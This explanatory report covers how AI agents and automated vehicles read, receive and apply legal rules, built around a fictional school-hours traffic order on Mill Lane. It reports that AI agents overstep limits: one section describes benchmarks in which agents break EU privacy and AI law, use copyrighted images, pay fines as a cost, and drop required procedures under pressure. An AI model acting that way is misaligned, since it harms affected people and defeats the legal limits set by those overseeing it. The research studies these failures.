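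Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. Its seven errors were all wrongful refusals, and it repeated each one in all ten reruns, so a majority vote among its answers would not have helped. When the prompt included a warning about exceptions, wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 people who did not qualify, including some with 499 hours. Its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

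A developer who adjusts a prompt because the vans keep taking detours around Mill Lane could unknowingly cause them to enter the lane when they should stay out.

### The same name, a different model

In April 2026, the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompts and software. The models had the same names and their makers had announced no new versions, but some results differed.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
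|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (the original 58 and 16 more) |

The insurance test used a policy with five successive exceptions, some of which depend on the project's value. In March, GPT-5.4 applied one of these exceptions correctly to a project worth £800 million but not to one worth exactly £500 million, the value at which the exception begins. In April it got both right.

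The results for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each changed by two cases, which could be chance. The change in Opus is harder to attribute to chance, because seven failures that had persisted through seventy attempts fell to one within weeks. A customer cannot tell whether the company had changed the model or only the way it ran it. GPT-5.3 could not be retested because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Most of the scores that changed went up, so the March results don't show what models can do now. By April, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 all had perfect scores on the insurance cases, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to reason briefly before answering, and 19 on its default setting, where it answered at once. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, which would probably do better.

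The wording of the prompt can matter even more than an update. On a separate set of 154 questions about contract clauses, GPT-5.4 scored 54% with a standard prompt that included worked examples, because it answered "yes" to almost every question. Without the examples it scored 93%.

All three authors work for Aethis, which is developing a rival to having models read the law directly. Its product uses a language model to draft rules and a fixed engine to apply them. The company is piloting it on British immigration cases, with solicitors making the decisions. The engine scored 100% in every test described so far except the contract questions, but the perfect scores mean little because they measure whether the engine agrees with rules the researchers encoded for it, and those same rules defined the correct answers. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist has checked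 them. To their credit, Simpson and colleagues acknowledge all this, have published their data, and withdrew an earlier finding they could not reproduce.

A fairer comparison used 949 questions from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks written by other people. A model extracted the facts from a description, then the engine applied a rule to them. Together they answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. On 47 questions about hearsay evidence, where the rule has several parts, they got 45 right, compared with 40 for GPT-5.4, 39 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Sonnet 4.6. But on the six types of task the researchers chose at random, most of which required a single judgement about a text, the combination had no statistically significant advantage over Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. These six types also produced 46 of the 49 errors, since the engine can do little to correct a fact the model has misread.

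The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Fixed code helps when many conditions must be combined correctly, though this benefit may shrink as models improve. Code also gives consistent answers over time, and it will keep this advantage over even better models as long as their makers can change them without notice.

### Whether agents obey the law while they work

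An agent can understand a law and still break it. *Law-Following AI* calls agents "AI henchmen" if they serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that is worth the risk. Several research groups have tested whether current agents behave this way while completing a task.

*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* introduces a test called LARA, which opened on 27 May 2026. It places a model in a simulated business, where it can send emails, edit customer records and make phone calls. The model then gets an instruction that would normally be fine but that it can't carry out in this situation without breaking the GDPR or the AI Act. A panel of AI judges reads the record and decides whether the model did something prohibited. Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law* gives the results for six models:

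| Model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% |

The EU bans exploiting elderly people and inferring employees' emotions at work, but no model ever refused in the two tests that involved these practices. Telling the agents to comply with the law was not enough to make them do so.

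The designers built each scenario around a conflict between the job and the law, so these scores do not show how often an agent breaks the law in ordinary tasks. The judges were also models and may have made mistakes, but the gap between 54% and 7% is too large for such mistakes to explain. It suggests that a company's choice of model matters a great deal. The makers of all six models have since released newer ones, so the table shows only how models performed in spring 2026.

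Agents also break rules when they have an easy legal alternative. In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) asked leading agents of mid-2026 to build websites, design merchandise and prepare presentations for investors. The agents could use public-domain pictures for every task, but they sometimes chose copyrighted ones they had no right to use. Open-weight models did this more often when the user had certain preferences or when time was short.

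Giving an agent the text of the law helps, but does not ensure that it complies. *EU-Agent-Bench* (October 2025) tested agents with harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law, and checked the exact commands they sent to their software tools. Agents given the relevant regulation did better but still sometimes broke it. The models tested are now more than a year old.

An agent's compliance may also depend on which parts of the law it receives. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models handling purchases for a company under environmental rules. Stating the penalty for a violation could make violations more likely, because the model then weighed the fine against the savings and decided to pay. If this holds more widely, a council that publishes its traffic orders as data might do better to leave out the amount of the fine.

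Pressure from people has a similar effect. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), agents that kept completing their tasks under pressure often did so by dropping required procedures, and messages that appealed to authority triggered this most reliably. A delivery company's dispatcher would apply this kind of pressure by telling a van's software that the manager wants the parcel there by nine.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* also combines the two ways of using models. It turns regulations into small executable rules and uses these to check every step that an agent takes. Such rules can block violations as well as detect them. Datla and colleagues filtered an assistant's output with three of the HIPAA rules that their pipeline had extracted. On 60 prompts, two thirds of which tried to disguise or split up a forbidden request, violations fell from 34% to 5%. The trial was small and a model judged the results,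 but the improvement was large and did not depend on making the assistant itself more likely to comply.

### What each use can guarantee

A fixed program always gives the same answer for the same facts. It can also be checked in ways that free text cannot. The Mill Lane code has five true-or-false inputs, which give 32 combinations, or 243 if each input can also be unknown. A lawyer could read the full list of outcomes in an afternoon. For longer rules, a solver can search for combinations of facts that lead to contradictory results.

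Simpson and colleagues claim this guarantee only for the last of three stages: finding the right legal text, turning it into rules, and running the rules. Their engine would still run a rule that had a dropped exception or an invented date. The inputs can also be false, and the lawyer's list of 32 outcomes does not protect against a calendar that wrongly marks a school day as a holiday.

When a model reads the law directly, its developer can offer only a success rate on certain cases, with a certain prompt, on a certain date. GPT-5.4 got all 74 insurance cases right, but by the usual statistical calculation its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 95%. A fleet that meets 1,000 such orders a day might then make up to 49 mistakes daily.

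A company can prevent silent updates by running its own frozen copy of a model with published weights, so that it knows the model in the van is the one it tested. But a frozen model can react to small differences in wording, and nobody can list every way a legal text and a street scene might be described to it.

Speed is a practical limit too. GPT-5.4 took two to five seconds to decide a case, while the engine took less than a thousandth of a second. At 30 mph, a van travels 27 to 67 metres while it waits for the model. Newer models may be quicker, and the van could query the model about Mill Lane before setting out, but not about a constable who has just stepped into the road.

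For a rule like the Mill Lane order, the best arrangement at present is to have a model draft the code, check it against a lawyer's test cases, and run it as a fixed program in the van. A second model could read the rule independently for comparison, but models can share a misreading just as programmers can. In the 20 harder insurance cases, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same wrong answer to one question. Having a model read the law directly makes more sense when nobody has encoded that law and the agent would otherwise take no account of it, or for noticing when a term like "access to premises" needs a person's judgement.

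Somebody also has to keep testing the code after the vans are on the road. A program that reads UTC as local time will send every van into Mill Lane at 08:40 on every school day from late March to late October.

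## How an official rule reaches the agent

A correct program for the Mill Lane order does not help a van that never receives it or still runs last month's version. Every developer of automated vehicles still has to gather local rules for itself. ISO/TC 204's *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021), a draft from an international committee on transport standards, called this a large barrier because most countries have thousands of authorities that make such rules. The rules can differ a lot. According to the draft, a delivery robot could weigh up to 550 pounds in Pennsylvania but only 120 in Washington state.

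The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published a plan for official rule data, meaning records of rules that the responsible authority publishes for machines to use. The plan is the ISO 24315 series. *Intelligent transport systems — Management of electronic traffic regulations (METR) — Part 1* (2025) defines the terms, and *Part 2* (2025) describes how the system should operate. The series covers the distribution of rules but not their content, so a vague order will still be vague when it reaches the van.

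### From the council to the van

The process starts with whoever has the legal power to make rules for an area. On a public road this is usually a government body, such as the council. On a business park or a university campus it is usually the landowner. A rule then goes through six steps:

1. The council makes the order.
2. A translator turns the order into an electronic record, and a signing organisation adds a digital signature.
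3. A distributor collects the records for an area.
4. Vehicles receive the records they need.
5. Each vehicle checks the signature and acts on the rule.
6. If a vehicle finds a mistake, it sends a report and somebody investigates.

An organisation other than the council can translate a rule. ISO/TC 204 expected that some authorities would never publish their rules, because publishing takes time and effort, and that other organisations would do it for them. The digital rule would then come from a different source than the legal one, so the draft requires a way for the authority that made the rule to check that the stored version is a correct interpretation. This may be the most useful requirement in the document, because programmers often misread statutes. For a short traffic order, the check should take an official only a few minutes.

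### The Mill Lane record

Each region can adapt the ISO series or extend formats it already uses, such as DATEX II for European traffic information. Because ISO does not prescribe a single file format, the field names below are invented, but most of the ideas behind them are ISO's.

```
id:           mill-lane-school-hours
version:      2 (replaces version 1)
issuer:       the council, as traffic authority
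source:       Mill Lane order, article 3
place:        entrance from High Street; entrance from Church Road
vehicles:     motor vehicles
effect:       must not enter
hours:        08:15 to 09:15, Europe/London time
condition:    school day (look up: council school calendar)
exceptions:   access to premises *
              directed by a constable
starts:       1 September 2026, 00:00
ends:         not set
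fresh until:  14 September 2026, 00:00
signature:    the signing organisation's signature over all the fields above
```

The *place* field lists entrances because the order forbids only entering. If the record marked the whole street as closed, a van that entered legally and was still unloading would seem to be breaking the rule. Leaving out the Church Road entrance would be worse, since vans could then drive in there. Naming the time zone prevents a program from reading UTC as British time all summer.

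ISO calls a rule like this "condition-based" and defines "supporting data" as outside information that affects how a rule applies, such as the current time. The record only points to the calendar for school days, so the van still has to look them up there. The record includes the exceptions, even though software may be unable to resolve them, because without them the van would have a stricter rule than the one the council made.

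The *ends* and *fresh until* fields are easy to confuse. The restriction has no end date, but this copy expires after a week, and the van should then fetch another even if nothing has changed. ISO also distinguishes a rule that exists from one that is in effect, so at noon the Mill Lane ban is "implemented" but "inactive".

A rule can stop applying in several ways. If the council repeals the order, the rule is "rescinded" from that date, and earlier breaches still count. If the council temporarily replaces it, the rule is "overridden" and applies again later. A "revoked" rule was never enforceable. In ISO's example, somebody entered the hours wrongly, so an electronic parking ban began at 03:00 instead of 08:00. An operator accused of breaking such a rule at 04:00 would need to know whether it had been rescinded, overridden or revoked, so the van should log which version of the record it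 used for each decision.

### What a signature proves

To sign the record, a computer reduces it to a short string of characters called a hash, which changes if anybody alters even one digit of the record. The computer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. The van calculates the hash itself and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the record came from the holder of the secret key and nobody has changed it since.

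The van must also check who holds the key and whether that organisation may sign rules for Mill Lane. A neighbouring council could produce a valid signature but have no power over the street. ISO assumes that a rule never extends beyond its maker's boundaries, so the van can reject any record whose rule does.

A signature stays valid after the rule has changed, so an attacker or a badly configured server could keep sending the van version 1 forever. The version number and the freshness date guard against this. Signing each record separately also does not protect against a missing record, because the van has nothing to check. The distributor could solve this by signing a list of every record for the area.

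None of this makes the record correct. The parking ban that began at 03:00 would have passed every one of these checks.

### When the record and the sign disagree

ISO reserves the term "unobservable rule" for a rule whose sign many of the people affected cannot perceive because of snow, graffiti, damage or removal. The Mill Lane restriction fits this definition, but an expired permit does not, although no camera could detect the expiry either.

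When the van reaches the lane, its record shows a ban but its camera finds no sign. ISO calls this a "discrepancy". The van reports it to a discrepancy handler, who passes it on to the part of the system that manages the rules. Investigators may reject the report, for example because a parked lorry was hiding the sign. If they confirm it, the authority corrects the record, the sign or both. (The vocabulary has a discrepancy of its own. It defines a "detected discrepancy" as one that somebody has identified "but not detected", where the last word should presumably be "reported".)

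A fleet could easily swamp this process. If 200 vans with the same software pass the same dirty sign, the handler receives 200 reports that amount to one observation.

ISO leaves the legal effect of electronic rules to national or local law, and notes that many places are starting with records that only supplement the signs. In Britain the paper order prevails over its digital extract, but courts have refused to enforce orders without adequate signs. An operator therefore needs its own policy for the days or weeks before somebody settles a discrepancy between the digital record, the order and the signs.

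When two sources conflict, an agent can obey the stricter one, provided that one is stricter and obeying it is safe. Suppose the sign at Mill Lane gives the hours as 08:00 to 09:00 and the record gives 08:15 to 09:15. The van would stay out from 08:00 to 09:15 and lose very little. But if the sign makes a street one-way to the east and the record makes it one-way to the west, neither source is stricter. And if a record still shows a 30 mph limit for roadworks that finished last month, a van that brakes for it on an open motorway may cause a crash.

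### How far delivery has got

England has the central store, but councils are not yet required to use it. The Department for Transport opened its digital traffic order service as a public trial in late 2025, after a private trial with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025). As of 29 September 2026, regulations setting out the detail had still to go before Parliament, according to *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, a tracker from AppyWay, which sells digitisation to councils. Councils would then have about twelve weeks to start putting new orders into the digital format. Older orders, such as one from 2015, might stay on paper until the council next amended them.

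The scheme should also help with short-term measures. TransportXtra's *Digital TROs will make data freely available to drivers says DfT* mentions temporary speed limits and road closures, which have not been updating automatically.

Elsewhere in Europe, road authorities are still working out what to digitise. In *Digital twin use cases*, Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen (2025) asked road operators for their priorities. The operators put speed limits, road markings, direction rules and regulations that change during the day in the top group, roadworks and closures in the second, and height and weight limits in the fourth. That order is a little surprising, since a driver can usually see a lane marking but not that a road will close at nine tonight. Makers of detailed maps told the project they worried about the quality and reliability of the design data road operators supply. Soni and colleagues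 conclude that physical signs will remain essential for the foreseeable future, partly because human drivers still need them.

Speed limits have gone further than other official rules in reaching machines. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 must have a system that works out the limit, usually from a camera and a map, and warns a driver who exceeds it. The EU's technical rules require the system to get the limit right for at least 90% of the distance in a road test.

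That may be good enough for a warning. ISO/TC 204 points out that a satnav's speed limit is only informative and the driver has to obey the sign even if the satnav is wrong, whereas an automated driving system needs information it can trust. A test based on distance also gives short restrictions almost no weight. A 200-metre school zone is 0.2% of a 100-kilometre drive, so a car could miss it every time and still pass.

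Drones depend on data even more, because there are no signs in the air. EU countries that create drone zones must publish them in a common digital format, including how long they are valid. Most of the heavier consumer drones must be able to load these zones and warn the pilot before the drone enters one. If a drone has no pilot to respond to the warning, its operator has to decide beforehand which zones the software must treat as closed. The manufacturer DJI used to block flights in many restricted areas, but in January 2025 it replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

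That same month, a hobbyist's drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, in airspace that the US aviation authority had closed because of the fires. The closure was temporary, so a map loaded before the fires started would not have shown it.

### Rules that change after the download

A permanent restriction suits what ISO calls "pulled" distribution, in which the van downloads a week's rules before it leaves the depot. But if a water main bursts on Tuesday and the council closes Mill Lane, Monday's download is wrong even though its freshness date is days away. ISO calls the closure an "emergent" rule, which the council has to push to vehicles, often through a roadside transmitter.

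ISO counts a range of less than a kilometre as local. At 30 mph, a van that picks up the signal one kilometre away reaches the transmitter in about 75 seconds, or about 34 seconds at 65 mph. The van has enough time to turn off a street, but on a motorway it may already have passed the last exit.

A van that receives no messages cannot tell whether the lane is open or its radio has failed. The distributor could send a signed message every minute, even when no rule has changed, so that a missing message would indicate a fault and the van could treat the lane's status as unknown instead of open.

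Roadworks cause a further problem because they often don't follow the plan. An authority may approve a closure from 21:00, but a delayed crew may not put out the cones until 22:30. ISO would allow the authority to let a contractor switch a particular closure on and off within set limits. The people who know when the lane actually closes could then update the record, though they might forget to do so at the end of a night shift.

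### The Waymo closures of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake them. Potter describes footage in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

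Waymo had tried to fix the construction problem in June, after the incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software updates that improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards, along with operational changes to identify planned zones and keep cars out of them. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June, but Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

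If the Route 101 closure was planned, a good feed could have listed the closed lanes, the stretch of road and the approved hours. The cars could then have left at an earlier exit. A feed could also have helped a car that was unsure what it was seeing, because a few cones are much stronger evidence of a closure when the feed lists one at the same place. California's transport department already publishes planned lane closures as data, with codes that show when a crew has started and finished.

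But the feed could not have shown where the crew had put each cone that night, or whether a gap was an open lane or an entrance for works vehicles. Software can also respond wrongly to correct data. A system that gives too much weight to avoiding other hazards, a possible cause of the May incidents, might also give too little weight to a record. The June changes included better use of information about planned works, but cars still drove into closures in the autumn, which suggests that the information was incomplete or not enough.

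The incident on Interstate 280 would have been much harder to prevent with a feed, because in a traffic break the restriction moves down the road with the patrol cars. A record with a fixed place and time would be out of date before anyone could sign it.

A patrol car could instead broadcast its own signed message telling nearby vehicles not to pass. ISO's vocabulary already covers a similar notice from an emergency vehicle that it is responding to a call. Every patrol car would need a transmitter, and an automated vehicle would still have to recognise the officers whenever the transmitter failed.

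Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo has no final remedy, so its driverless cars are staying off freeways for now. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the other, which concerns officers directing traffic at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for intersections on 6 November, the day of the freeway traffic break. The freeway incident does not show that the update failed, because the update did not cover freeways.

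California has a way to send urgent rules to driverless fleets. In April 2026, California DMV announced regulations that let local emergency officials close an area to automated vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the closure message. The official sets how long the closure lasts and can extend it, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

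This would work well for a house fire, but a car on a freeway at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes. The format is also loose, since an official can identify the area by address, intersection, coordinates or another reasonable method, according to *California AB 1777* (Khorrami Martinez, 2026). If the message gives only an intersection, the company has to work out which streets around it are closed, and two companies may draw different boundaries.

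### Copyright reservations

Software agents that collect material from the web have to look for rules issued by thousands of private publishers. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone who has lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, or automated analysis. Rightsholders can opt out, except when certain organisations are mining for scientific research. For works online, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

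Publishers most often use a file called robots.txt, which sits at a standard address on a website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

These lines bar GPTBot, OpenAI's program for collecting training material, from the whole site. The file identifies programs by name and has no field for their purpose, so these lines don't affect a program that another company launches later. A publisher can bar every program at once, but may then disappear from search results. A newer format, the TDM Reservation Protocol, solves this by letting a publisher reserve data mining rights specifically.

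Many websites instead put the reservation in their terms of use, in ordinary sentences. Courts in Hamburg have considered whether that counts as machine-readable. LAION, a German non-profit, built a dataset of nearly six billion links to pictures, each paired with a description. In 2021 its software downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check that the picture matched its description. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content, and Kneschke sued.

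The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024 because LAION had made the copy for scientific research, which a reservation cannot exclude. But the court was inclined to treat ordinary language as machine-readable, since modern AI can understand it. The Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal in December 2025, but it was not persuaded that the technology of 2021 could have automatically read and acted on a reservation in ordinary language. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

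The directive itself gives publishers a good argument, because its recitals mention a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means. It would also be odd for a company that sells a model able to analyse contracts to claim that its own software could not read a site's terms. But a program that visits billions of pages needs a clear instruction in a predictable place. Running a language model on every site's terms costs money, and wording such as "for personal use only" may leave unclear whether the site reserves the right to data mining.

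Both courts treated the answer as dependent on the technology available at the time of copying. A sentence that was not machine-readable in 2021 may therefore be machine-readable in 2026, even if its wording is the same. A developer whose agent can already read a site's terms should assume that a clear reservation in them counts as machine-readable. A publisher who wants certainty should also state the reservation in a standard format.

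Unlike the Mill Lane record, these reservations do not have to be signed, and robots.txt has no field for the date a rule began. A reservation on a website also is not copied with the work, so an agent that finds a photograph reposted on another site sees no reservation.

### Attaching the law to an agent's mandate

A company's agent usually has a mandate, which sets out what it may do and on whose behalf. Some researchers want the mandate to include the applicable law in a form that software can check. In *Machine-readable governance* (September 2026), the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced a project on data rules for company agents. One such rule is purpose limitation, under which a company that collected addresses for delivery may not use them for something unrelated. The project will test whether existing rule vocabularies can express this rule, and whether a system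 can enforce it when an agent queries the data.

Purpose is harder to check than place or time. The system can check a van's position without knowing its errand, but an agent can run the same database query to plan a delivery or to target an advert. To tell these apart, the system has to know what the agent is trying to do, and it may have only the agent's own account.

Blycha and colleagues propose a broader scheme because, they argue, current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. A registry would link each agent to a responsible person or company, and a digital legal document would govern what the agent may do. The document's "legal context clause" would supply the current legislation, regulations and court decisions for checking each act. The responsible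 person or company could also revoke the agent's authority altogether.

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to £5,000 on an order, and the government places sanctions on one of its suppliers at midnight. The agent's spending limit has not changed, but the clause should block an order to that supplier at 00:01.

An agent can apply a new law only if it receives it in time. This is easier for sanctions because governments already publish the lists of names as data. Few governments publish employment or consumer law as official computer code, so for most purchases the agent would have to rely on a private company's encoding or have a language model read the text.

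## How an agent establishes the facts a rule depends on

Even with the current, validly signed Mill Lane record and a program that encodes the order correctly, the van will enter the lane at 08:40 if its copy of the school calendar wrongly shows a holiday. Checking the code again would not reveal the mistake, because the error is in the calendar. Robodebt similarly turned averaged incomes into debts that people did not owe.

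### What the agent can observe

Engineers write the problem as o = h(s). The state, s, is everything that is true of the agent and its surroundings at a given moment, and h stands for all the sensors and data sources that turn the world into input. The agent receives only the observation, o. If two states produce the same observation, no software can tell them apart. Once the pupils are indoors, Mill Lane on a Tuesday in term looks the same as Mill Lane on a Tuesday in half-term. Adding a calendar to the data sources would make the two observations differ, whereas a sharper camera would not.

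*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard model for such situations, the partially observable Markov decision process. This model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the probability that an action will lead from one state to another. The agent uses its past observations and actions to work out a "belief", which assigns a probability to every state it might be in.

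The van measures some facts, such as its speed, its position and the angle of a constable's arm. These measurements are usually off by a little, and engineers can estimate how much. The van has to look up status facts, such as whether it is a school day or whether a permit is valid, and each entry is either right or wrong.

Looking up a status fact often also depends on a measurement. Looking up a lorry's permit requires a camera to read the number plate, and one misread character will return another vehicle's record or none. To look up the restrictions on Mill Lane, the van has to determine that it is there.

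An agent can also combine several sources to establish one fact. Constant and colleagues give the example of a Californian rule for testing automated vehicles on public roads, which requires evidence of $5 million in insurance and a driver with the right class of licence. The system starts with a 30% probability that the car is on a public road. Map data raises this to 63%, and a sensor reading raises it to 68%. The system then treats the more likely answer as certain and applies the rule. This discards the probability, which is the most useful part of the calculation. A van that did the same with a 68% probability of a school holiday would drive into Mill Lane despite a 32% chance that the ban applied.

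### When a register has no entry

A lorry missing from Nottingham's list of permits may have no permit, or the council may have granted one this morning and not yet recorded it, or recorded it under the lorry's old number plate. Some land in England has an owner but has never been registered, and a landowner's consent to a drone landing may exist only in an email or a conversation. In Constant and colleagues' logic, evidence for a condition establishes it, but without that evidence the condition may or may not be met.

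If a program treats a missing entry as proof that something doesn't exist, the harm again depends on how the rule uses that fact. If the van's permit is missing from the register, the van may only have to take a detour. But where a rule forbids drones to land without the owner's consent, a program that finds no owner on the register may conclude that no consent is needed and land the drone on private property. A camera that fines every unlisted lorry will fine some drivers who have paid for their permits.

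A missing entry is also weaker evidence that a lorry has no permit where permits are common. Suppose a register contains 95% of valid permits and no false ones. On a street where 10% of lorries have a permit, an unlisted lorry has about a 0.6% chance of having one. Outside a depot where 90% have permits, the chance is 31%, even though the register is just as complete there.

For some registers, a missing entry proves that the legal status does not exist. A British self-driving authorisation does not exist until it appears in the register, so a vehicle missing from a current copy is not authorised, though a listed vehicle may have just been suspended. Anyone programming a lookup therefore needs to know whether the entry creates the status or only records it. The program should also distinguish "not listed" from "no answer", since a server failure is not evidence of whether a permit exists.

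### Five facts at the entrance to Mill Lane

The five inputs of the Mill Lane code are the type of vehicle, the time, the school day, access to premises and the constable's direction. Suppose the van gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

> 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

so on roughly one visit in ten the program works from at least one false fact. The verdict can still be right, because many errors make no difference. If it is noon, a wrong school calendar does not matter.

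| The true situation | What it takes to get the verdict wrong | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| School day, 08:40, short cut, no constable | Any error | 90.4% |
| School day, noon, short cut, no constable | The time wrong and everything else right | 98.2% |
| Sunday, noon, short cut, no constable | The time and the day both wrong, everything else right | 99.96% |
| School day, 08:40, resident's car, constable waving it in | Both exceptions missed, everything else right | 99.96% |

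The program is least accurate when the ban applies, because it must establish all five facts to reach that verdict. A fleet that passes the lane at noon on 95 school days for every five visits during the restricted hour would get about 98% of its verdicts right overall. It would still enter unlawfully on almost one in ten of its visits during the restricted hour, when children are there. An operator should report overall accuracy and the rate of unlawful entry during the restricted hour separately.

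Errors are seldom independent. If they always happened together, all five facts would be right 98% of the time, and if they never did, 90%, so assuming independence is cautious. Assuming equal reliability is less realistic, because the van will hardly ever get its own vehicle type wrong but may often fail to detect a constable.

### A robot arm and a forbidden cell

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a robot with a working set of encoded rules did when its facts were false. In a simulator, a robot arm with a paddle pushed a 9 cm cube across a board of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube started in an outer cell and had to reach the opposite one. The centre cell was normally off-limits. The team ran eight such tasks in 50 variations each, for a total of 400 runs per version of the robot.

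The robot received a camera image and the position of its own arm, but not the position of the cube. A learned "world model" predicted the result of each push the robot was considering, and small programs called probes read the cube's position from that prediction. These readings became facts for a legal layer written in defeasible deontic logic, the same logic as the Mill Lane code. The robot planned up to three pushes ahead and discarded any push predicted to put the cube somewhere unlawful.

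The rules resembled those of a site with a checkpoint. When the sign was yellow, the robot had to take the cube to a yellow cell first. If the cube had stayed out of the centre on the way, the sign turned green and the centre opened. Otherwise the sign turned red and the robot had to stop moving. A cube in the centre unlawfully had to go to the nearest lawful cell.

The robot with the legal layer complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored the law. When the team gave it the cube's true positions from the simulator, with the same rules and planner, compliance rose to 93%. False facts therefore lowered compliance by 28.3 percentage points. The team attributes the failures in the remaining 7% of runs to the limits of the simulated environment.

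The dimensions help explain why the position errors did so much harm. A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has about 2 cm to spare on each side, but the average error in its predicted position was 3.1 cm. One error in ten was at least 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred was at least 19 cm, which is wider than a cell.

Adding a safety margin recovered most of the loss. When the legal layer treated the cube as extending 4 cm beyond its edges, compliance rose to 88.7%. The robot also completed more tasks, because breaking the law less often meant it spent less time frozen by a red sign. However, a 4 cm margin is too small to compensate for a 19 cm error. The team tried several margins on these tasks and left choosing the best one to later work, so 4 cm might work less well elsewhere.

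False facts also made the robot repair breaches that had never happened. The duty to leave the centre arose 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The robot still had to change its goal, and the compliance score did not penalise this. If the Mill Lane order included a duty to leave after an unlawful entry, a van parked lawfully on the High Street might pull into traffic because a ten-metre error in its satellite position placed it in Mill Lane.

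The team found these cases by comparing the robot's log, which recorded each rule and the facts behind it, with the true positions in the simulator. A van's operator would not have the true positions and would need video or another independent record to check the log against.

In another experiment, the team added a rule during each run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these a green sign had allowed it to be there until the change revoked the sign. The robot got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152. An agent that checks a permission only once per trip could miss such a change.

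These results come from one simulated task with a single forbidden cell. The simulator stopped the cube from rotating and changed the sign according to the cube's true position, so no official record was ever out of date. Planning took 12.5 seconds for each push, which is too slow for traffic, while the legal reasoning took less than a fiftieth of a second. The 28-point loss is specific to this camera and board, and larger cells would probably have reduced it. The figure shouldn't be applied to Mill Lane, where the most doubtful facts come from a calendar and a gesture.

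### What counts as being in the cell

Waldner and colleagues also showed that the compliance rate depends on how an engineer measures "in the cell". They took the runs of the law-abiding robot and scored the centre-cell rule again in four ways:

| Compliance with the centre-cell rule | Centre point of the cube | Whole cube |
|---|---|---|
| Only where the cube comes to rest | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Along its whole path | 94.8% | 65.5% |

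The strictest and loosest measures differ by 32.3 points on the same robot movements, and both are defensible readings of a rule that sounds clear. The team rescored the runs without repeating them, so the table does not show what a robot would do if its planner enforced the looser measure, though it would probably take more shortcuts.

The Mill Lane order has the same gap, because it forbids a vehicle to "enter" but does not specify which part of the vehicle must cross which line. A van turning round at the junction may put its front wheels a metre into the lane while the satellite antenna on its roof stays outside. Waldner and colleagues want each rule to come with the measure its drafters had in mind. The council could add the coordinates of a boundary line to its record, with a note that a vehicle enters when any wheel crosses that line.

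Traffic researchers already make such choices. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how one team encoded Germany's duty to keep a "sufficient distance" using help from lawyers, court interpretations and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule of thumb gives 50 metres, while a two-second gap is about 56 metres. A car following at 53 metres would therefore comply under the rule of thumb but not under a two-second standard.

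Another team in the survey allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how police enforce them, and a third derived its thresholds from large amounts of human driving data. A threshold based on court interpretations is more likely to represent the law than one based on what drivers usually do, since drivers may usually be breaking the law.

### Research that assumes correct readings

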